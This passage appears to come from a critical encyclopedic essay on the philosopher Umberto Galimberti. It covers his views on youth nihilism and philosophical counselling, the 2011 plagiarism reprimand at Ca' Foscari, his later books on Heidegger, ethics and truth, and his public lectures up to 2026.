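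He uses "nihilism" here in Nietzsche's sense, not Severino's. Nihilism in this sense sets in only when one set of values collapses and no other takes its place. The French Revolution, for example, left nobody without values, because it replaced a society ordered by rank with one based, at least formally, on citizenship and equality.

Nietzsche's definition has two further parts, and Galimberti connects each to how young people live. The first is that the aim is missing. People make an effort now for something they expect later, so young people who cannot picture the future have no reason to study or to start anything. They have only the present, and they try to live it as intensely as possible to bury their anxiety. The second is that there is no answer to the question "why?". Young people ask what they are doing in a world that treats them as a problem, though Galimberti does not mean that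 they are bound to consider suicide. Some sleep until noon and live at night so as not to feel each day how little they count.

From this he concludes that the distress is cultural, not psychological. People have always asked why they suffer, but he says, following Günther Anders, that the young now ask what their existence is for, and find it unbearable because it lacks meaning, not because it contains pain. If so, drugs and psychotherapy treat the victim without addressing the cause. In his view, religion cannot help because God is dead, and the Enlightenment's trust in reason cannot help because the only kind of reason that still prevails is the search for efficient means.

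He also has an explanation for why the young cannot say what is wrong. In Paris in 2004 he met Miguel Benasayag, who had opened an advice service for troubled young people with a psychiatrist. Benasayag told him that they came in saying something was wrong, but answered "I don't know" when he asked what it was. Galimberti told Crosato that people develop in three stages. They start with natural impulses, which they express in gestures, as bullies do. They then develop emotion, the echo of their own acts within them. Finally, they learn feelings, once from myths and now from novels and poems. Reading about boredom or grief, he said, lets people recognise it when they feel it, rather than feeling only a nameless anguish. This is why he complains so often about schools that buy computers and neglect literature.

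Crosato asked why anyone should persuade young people that they are unwell if they do not notice it themselves. Galimberti answered that they do notice but cannot name what is wrong. This claim is easier to defend than the one that opens the book, because a person who says "something is wrong" has at least reported a symptom. Young people cannot contradict the book's version, since Galimberti can take their cheerfulness as a sign that they are unaware.

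The conclusion about treatment is the weakest part of Galimberti's argument. Distress with a social cause can still respond to individual treatment, just as a doctor can treat a lung disease caused by bad air. In the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study, an American trial first reported in 2004, about seven in ten depressed teenagers improved markedly on medication combined with cognitive behavioural therapy, against about a third on a placebo. Galimberti is mostly writing about people who would not qualify for a diagnosis, as these patients did, but he makes no exception for diagnosed patients when he calls the treatments ineffective.

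Money and work also explain more than he allows. In 2007, around one in five Italians aged 15 to 24 who wanted a job could not find one, and by 2014 over 40 per cent could not. Galimberti mentions that society "parks" the young in universities, master's courses and insecure jobs, but he treats this as a sign of cultural decline. Young people whose contracts all last three months may be unable to picture the future because their prospects really are uncertain.

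He is more practical about power between the generations. He told Crosato that modern medicine has put three generations in competition instead of two. The grandparents hold the power, the parents wait for it, and the children stay "young" until forty. In his view, such a society wastes the years from fifteen to thirty, when people are strongest and most inventive. One of his examples is wrong. Mathematicians have no Nobel Prize because Alfred Nobel's will did not provide for one, not because they do their best work too young. He applied the argument to himself when he reached retirement. The university offered him two more years of teaching, and he refused in order to make room for others.

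He later softened the diagnosis by adding a group he calls active nihilists, who accept that no purpose is given but pursue their plans anyway. In 2018 he told VareseNews that they were no more than 10 per cent of the young. Two years later he thought the share was "perhaps not small". Both estimates seem to be impressions, and much of his evidence comes from letters by young people who read newspapers and like to write. In 2023 a hostile opinion piece in the online magazine MOW, also without a survey, replied that the young are neither fragile nor lost, and want freedom to repair the environment and the world of work.

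### Philosophical counselling

Galimberti thinks that if ideas can cause distress, philosophers should treat those ideas. In philosophical counselling, a person examines his ideas in conversation with a philosopher and is not treated for an illness. Galimberti explained to Crosato how this differs from other kinds of help. A friend offers general comfort. A priest has a moral code, with rules for the pulpit and exemptions for the confessional. Psychologists deal with emotions that go back to a childhood trauma, a death or the end of a marriage. The counsellor helps a person map his problems, partly by reading and discussing books with him, so that his suffering no longer fills his whole life.

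In L'école valdôtaine, Galimberti writes that it is often enough to put ideas in order, decide which ones matter, and separate a person's own convictions from those picked up from others. He compares this to "individuation", Jung's term for becoming a distinct self. A man who says his principles prevent him from changing career might discover that he has no such principle, only the habit of twenty years in the same job. Galimberti returned to this idea in 2018, when he told VareseNews that people sometimes mistake old habits for principles.

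Cognitive therapy is an obvious rival to this approach. Its practitioners had been treating patients' ideas for half a century when Galimberti wrote in 2010 that nobody was looking after the cure of ideas. Albert Ellis, one of its founders, took from the Stoics the view that people suffer from their judgements about events. Cognitive therapists also screen for illness. A patient's conviction that he is worthless may be a symptom of depression, and reading will not resolve it if the counsellor fails to recognise the illness.

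Counselling is also hard to reconcile with *L'ospite inquietante*, in which Galimberti insists on changing the common culture instead of treating individuals. He has long accused therapists of adapting patients to a senseless world, yet he told Crosato that people cannot change the world and so have to let their ideas mature to fit it. He could defend counselling by saying that people who see through a myth are less likely to pass it on, so that culture changes one person at a time, but a therapist could defend therapy in the same way.

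In the 2010 article he also claims to have introduced the practice in Italy, though not to have invented it. The German philosopher Gerd Achenbach opened the first modern practice near Cologne in 1981. Italian practitioners had already founded a professional association, Phronesis, in 2003, two years before Galimberti published his main book on the subject, *La casa di psiche* ("The House of Psyche"). He probably did more than anyone to make the idea known to newspaper readers, but in 2014 Crosato still described it as little known in Italy.

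### The accusations and the reprimand

Short accounts usually date the first press accusations of plagiarism against Galimberti, led by the Milan daily il Giornale, to 2008. On 8 March 2011 the newspaper published an article by Tommy Cappellini about a "new case", with a headline about Galimberti heading for the Guinness book of records. Twelve days later Lauro Grassi, a researcher at the University of Milan, wrote in Tuttostoria's *Risorgimento plagiato* (2011) that il Giornale had been campaigning against Galimberti for some time. He named the Italian philosopher Salvatore Natoli and the Romanian philosopher Constantin Noica as victims.

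Grassi treats the plagiarism as notorious but prints none of the passages, so his note shows what the accusers were saying, not whether they were right. He was no ally of il Giornale, which he called the house organ of the Berlusconi family, and he wrote mainly to accuse one of its culture contributors of copying. Il Giornale had a political reason to go after a la Repubblica columnist, since la Repubblica was among the fiercest critics of Silvio Berlusconi, then prime minister. That may explain the newspaper's persistence, but it doesn't affect whether the passages matched.

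The university's inquiry is better evidence. According to Blitz Quotidiano, the academic senate of Ca' Foscari had received a complaint that Galimberti systematically copied and pasted in his scholarly work without properly citing his sources. At the end of May the deputy rector for evaluation, Agostino Cortesi, asked him to respond in writing to the charge of "book cloning". Galimberti replied on 8 June. On 22 July the university announced that its advisory board had examined the complaint and that the procedure had ended in a formal reprimand. The Blitz Quotidiano article gives no year, but it was almost certainly 2011, four months after il Giornale's "new case".

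The university asked Galimberti to cite his sources systematically in his scholarly writing, as researchers in Italy and abroad normally do. It also accepted that he had clarified most of the episodes the complaint attributed to him, and that he had already corrected the missing citations in later editions of the books.

The announcement, as Blitz Quotidiano reports it, refers to missing citations without naming authors or titles, so it does not settle what Galimberti drew from Natoli or Noica. It does show that he omitted citations, since otherwise he would have had nothing to correct. His way of writing made such omissions easier. In a magazine column he could retell other people's ideas in his own voice without anyone expecting a footnote, but the complaint concerned scholarly texts, where readers need to know whose words they are reading.

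The rector, Carlo Carraro, said the university examined its professors' work as carefully as that of its students, for whom it had introduced anti-plagiarism software. Blitz Quotidiano reported that during the software's trial period, Ca' Foscari suspended two students who had copied more than 80 per cent of their theses from the web. Galimberti received only a reprimand, though the university did not say how much of his work lacked citations.

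## Later books and public lectures (2012–2026)

Galimberti probably gave up his chair in 2012. He was still on the staff when Ca' Foscari issued the reprimand that Blitz Quotidiano reported, almost certainly in July 2011, and he spoke of his retirement as past when he talked to Crosato in March 2014. In 2012 he turned seventy, the usual age for Italian full professors to leave. He told Crosato that the Greeks had taught him to stop, because their oracle at Delphi warned people not to overstep their limits.

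Di Lorenzo's *Compro quindi (non) sono* reports a 2024 talk to finance directors, and the speaker note beside the article gives Galimberti the outdated title of full professor. Heos.it's *Le disavventure della verità* (2025) makes the same mistake.

### A new beginning for thought

*Heidegger e il nuovo inizio* ("Heidegger and the New Beginning", 2020) has the subtitle "Thought at the Decline of the West", which repeats a phrase from the title of Galimberti's first book. In that book, published in 1975, he used Heidegger to explain the decline and Jaspers to recover what objective knowledge leaves out. The 2020 title omits Jaspers, and Galimberti now sees a possible way forward from the decline.

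The idea of a new beginning comes from manuscripts that Heidegger wrote in the later 1930s. He thought the first Greek philosophers were struck by the fact that things show themselves at all. But they went on to ask what those things are, and in his view philosophers forgot being from then on. A new beginning would take up the question that the Greeks dropped. *L’epoca dell’immagine artificiale del mondo* describes the task as thinking of being as an event, which modern people stopped doing when they made themselves the subject to whom everything appears.

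The new beginning is neither a return to Greece nor a programme. Planning it would treat thought as a means to a result, the habit Heidegger wanted to leave behind. It is therefore hard to know when such a beginning is under way, and in 1933 Heidegger himself took the Nazi seizure of power for a great new start.

In autumn 2020, Galimberti applied Heidegger's distinction between fear and anguish to the pandemic when Veltroni (2020) interviewed him for Corriere della Sera. He said that fear has an object, such as a fire that a man runs away from, while anguish has none and resembles what a child feels when the light goes out. He thought the first lockdown had caused anguish, which at least made people disciplined, and that disorientation had followed. He considered this disorientation dangerous for democracy because people who cannot bear uncertainty start to want a strong man. But the interruption,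 he said, also gave people a chance to ask whether they had chosen their lives or had let an apparatus supply their identity along with their salary. He doubted that many would ask, since they already spent their weekends running away from themselves.

In 2021, some academics opposed the Covid pass that Italy required in its universities. According to MOW, Galimberti called the historian Alessandro Barbero and the philosophers Massimo Cacciari and Giorgio Agamben narcissists, and asked whether he had to risk his health for their freedom. His criticism fits his old complaint that Christianity taught people to put the individual before the community, but it does not address Barbero's objection. Barbero said he would have accepted compulsory vaccination and objected to the pass as a subterfuge.

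### The ethics of the wanderer

*Psiche e techne* left open the question of how people should act in the age of technology. Galimberti answers it in the 480-page *L'etica del viandante* ("The Ethics of the Wanderer", 2023).

An ethics of goals defines what people should aim at and judges their actions by that aim. In *Umberto Galimberti, L'etica del viandante*, a review for the European Journal of Analytic Philosophy, Blečić (2024) explains that Galimberti thinks such an ethics worked only while people believed in an ordered world. The Greeks saw nature as a fixed background to human effort. They believed that history had no final goal and that death ended each person's efforts, so their ethics taught people to respect limits. Judaism and Christianity put God in nature's place and made salvation the goal of history. Modern thinkers still believed history had a goal, but they expected science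 to achieve it by freeing people from ignorance, poverty and disease. Freud and the upheavals in physics and mathematics weakened that confidence, and in Galimberti's account Nazism destroyed it.

Galimberti argues that technology has no goal. He distinguishes acting, which serves an end the agent has in mind, from doing, which only produces results. A bank clerk who processes loan applications, for example, is held responsible for following the procedure but not for whether the loans do any good. Galimberti also questions whether people are free not to use a computer or mobile phone when banks and government offices expect it. He adds that technological experiments now take place in the world rather than in the safety of a laboratory, so people discover the harm when they are already suffering from it.

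The example of the loan clerk also shows where the argument goes too far. She may not choose what the bank finances, but its directors do, and a parliament can forbid them to finance certain things. People higher up the organisation are still responsible, though their responsibility is harder to see.

The wanderer is Galimberti's model for acting without a goal. Unlike a traveller, who treats everything between home and the destination as distance to get through, the wanderer has no destination or map and deals with difficulties as they come. Heos.it's *L'etica del viandante* (2023) distinguishes this from aimless drifting, because the wanderer accepts the lack of a goal as his own problem. He walks so as not to miss the landscape. In an extract printed in La Stampa, Galimberti (2023) presents this as a kind of freedom. If no plan lies behind events, each one is new, and the wanderer's freedom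 differs from that of a king who rules his realm because the wanderer does not rule even his own path.

The contrast comes from Nietzsche, who writes in the last aphorism of the first volume of *Human, All Too Human*, the book from which Galimberti takes his opening quotation, that a person with some freedom of mind feels like a wanderer rather than a traveller to a final destination, because there is no such destination. Galimberti adds the ancient virtue of measure, which has to take the place of rules. He also compares all human beings to Dante's Ulysses, a man of the frontier. This comparison fits badly with measure, because Ulysses drowns for sailing past the markers that Hercules set up to stop people going further.

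Galimberti's standard of measure is the life of the earth. Earlier ethics dealt mainly with what people owe one another, but technology now affects glaciers, oceans and other species. He therefore wants to replace anthropocentrism, which puts human beings at the centre, with biocentrism, which puts life there, because life belongs to nature, which existed before human beings and can go on without them. He also warns that the biosphere will end if the whole planet adopts the Western way of life.

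These are two different arguments, and the second is much stronger. But it gives someone who cares only about people just as good a reason to protect the biosphere, since people cannot live without it. A biocentrist would need the first argument to decide cases where human interests conflict with other life. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, and a strict biocentrist would at least hesitate to wipe out the mosquitoes that carry it, if scientists could do so. He cannot settle the question by pointing out that nature came first, because being older does not make something more valuable.

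Blečić finds the message attractive but doubts that anyone could follow it. She asks what will guide the wanderer in a particular situation if he rejects every prescriptive ethics. She also points out that Galimberti calls for a brotherhood of all living and non-living things and for people to give up states and nations, and that such a society looks very much like a goal. Galimberti could answer in part that a limit need not be a goal, since a walker can refuse to trample a field without having a destination. But abolishing states would take a long common effort towards an agreed result, not just dealing with difficulties one at a time, and he says such an effort is no longer possible.

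She thinks giving up states is unrealistic because people need to form associations. The ozone hole, one of Galimberti's own examples of danger, also supports her view, because the Montreal Protocol was an agreement between states. Her complaint about his other examples is also fair. He gives little space to genetically modified crops and nuclear energy, though both have defenders who think they can benefit nature as well as people. A biocentrist who fears global warming has reason to consider nuclear power, since reactors emit very little carbon dioxide when they run.

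Blečić is less convincing when she replies that human beings made technology and still control it, since Galimberti's central argument since 1999 has been that making something does not guarantee control over it. She is more convincing when she says that he portrays technology almost as a person, greater than any human being, and that this leaves readers feeling helpless. She also suggests reversing his view that capitalism is subordinate to technology, which would give the wanderer more to do, because voters and governments can change the rules of a market.

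### From truth to effectiveness

*Le disavventure della verità* ("The Misadventures of Truth", 2025) is much shorter and has a simpler plan. Galimberti traces the meaning of "truth" from the Greeks to the present and argues that it has come to mean whatever works.

The Greek word for truth, *aletheia*, suggests something no longer hidden, which is how Heidegger read it. Truth in this sense belongs to things before it belongs to statements, and people reach it by looking. The Hebrew word, *emet*, has the same root as "amen" and suggests firmness and reliability. For Galimberti it also involves carrying out what God commands. Someone who speaks of a true friend uses "true" a little in the Hebrew way, meaning that the friend will keep his promises.

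Giornale di Brescia's *Galimberti e la metamorfosi della verità* (2026) reports that he explained the later steps in Brescia on 29 August 2026. For the early Greeks, nature was the finest expression of truth. Plato moved truth to a world of ideas beyond the sky, which the soul can grasp and the body only obscures. Augustine adopted this division but applied it to salvation instead of knowledge, placing truth and Christ in the soul and the world in the body. Modern science gave up eternal truths for exact statements, which it tests and discards when they fail. Marx, Freud and Nietzsche then did away with the idea that any truth is beyond dispute. This leaves the technical standard of reaching the most goals with the fewest means.

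Galimberti told an audience that he preferred Thomas Aquinas to Augustine, because Aquinas held that faith has nothing to do with truth and comes from the will to believe. Aquinas did say that the will moves a believer to assent where the evidence does not compel it, but he also said that faith assents to God as the first truth.

Galimberti's claim that science is exact but not true raises a larger difficulty. He said that scientists look for a match between a hypothesis and reality, but many philosophers, including Aquinas, define truth this way. He can deny that science is true only if he reserves the word for what is eternal and beyond correction, a standard close to that of his teacher Severino. Yet he drops this standard when he turns to politics. He said that when politicians call a massacre a "collateral effect" and the public accepts it, people's ability to think, judge and feel is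 damaged. That charge depends on its being true, in the ordinary sense, that a massacre took place. Effectiveness also cannot simply replace truth, since a bridge stands partly because its engineers' beliefs about the steel were true.

### On stage in 2026

The Brescia evening was part of the festival Rinascimento culturale. Galimberti filled Hangar 68, a large venue, and the reporter described the crowd as happy to be scolded. On 25 September he spoke about truth again at Trieste Next, a science festival, in the Verdi opera house. Poljsak (2026) reports in *Galimberti: Človeka oblikuje okolje, ki ga obdaja* that Galimberti repeated his criticism of the biblical idea of creation and described technology as a means of destroying nature.

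The other speaker that evening, the Oxford archaeologist Lambros Malafouris, used archaeological evidence to argue that the brain alone cannot explain thinking. When a person makes a stone tool, handling the stone shapes what he thinks and does, so he is not just carrying out a finished idea. This is close to Galimberti's 1999 proposal that psychology should start from action.

Most of Galimberti's other dates were in theatres, where organisers sell his talks as "lecture-shows". Zazoom's *Lezione spettacolo di Galimberti tra amore empatia e follia* (2026) covers one in Perugia in June, on love, empathy and madness in the age of technology. According to Zazoom's *Il bene e il male Educare le nuove generazioni sold out* (2026), a talk on good and evil and the education of the young, due on 24 October in Stezzano, near Bergamo, sold out the day before. He was also due to give a talk with the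 same title at the Teatro Olimpico in Rome on 2 December, but Zazoom's *Umberto Galimberti al Teatro Olimpico il 2 dicembre 2026* (2026) was published five days earlier and so cannot confirm that it took place. He is also a familiar guest on the talk shows of La7, a private television channel.

Sacchetto (2026) announced in *Umberto Galimberti torna ad Anzio* that Galimberti would return to Anzio on 23 January 2027 to lecture on "the illusion of freedom", after a successful visit the year before.

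### The complaint that he repeats himself

A 2023 opinion piece in MOW called Galimberti "the eternal return of himself", a joke on Nietzsche's idea that everything recurs. Several of his points do recur in his interviews and lectures. He told VareseNews (2018) that "to hope" and "to wish" are verbs of passivity, and repeated this to Veltroni in 2020. He also told Veltroni that science is exact but not true, and said so again in Brescia in 2026. In 2024 he told the finance directors that capitalism has to keep creating needs, that people who feel a need feel incomplete, and that happy people do not consume. He later ended the Perugia lecture with the same line about happy people.

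A defender could reply that each town hears the lecture for the first time, and that nobody blames a teacher for giving the same course every year. Heidegger thought that a thinker should keep to a single thought. Galimberti is also describing a process that he believes has lasted for centuries, so he has no reason to expect a new conclusion each season. He has added to his views, first with the active nihilists and then with the wanderer. MOW mentions Vattimo's defence that to philosophise is to copy, but that answers the charge of plagiarism, not the charge of repetition.

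Galimberti should still have checked his figures before repeating them. In 2024 he gave the finance directors exactly the same shares of the world's population and resources that he had given Crosato ten years earlier, though Asia's economies had grown a great deal in between.

MOW also objects to his nostalgia. It quotes him saying that tradition once held families together, that poverty made people virtuous, and that children who start playing with digital devices at six or seven lose the ability to write. The writer replies that their own grandparents grew up with that tradition and could hardly write a sentence without a mistake. In 1951, when Galimberti was nine, about one Italian in eight could not read or write.
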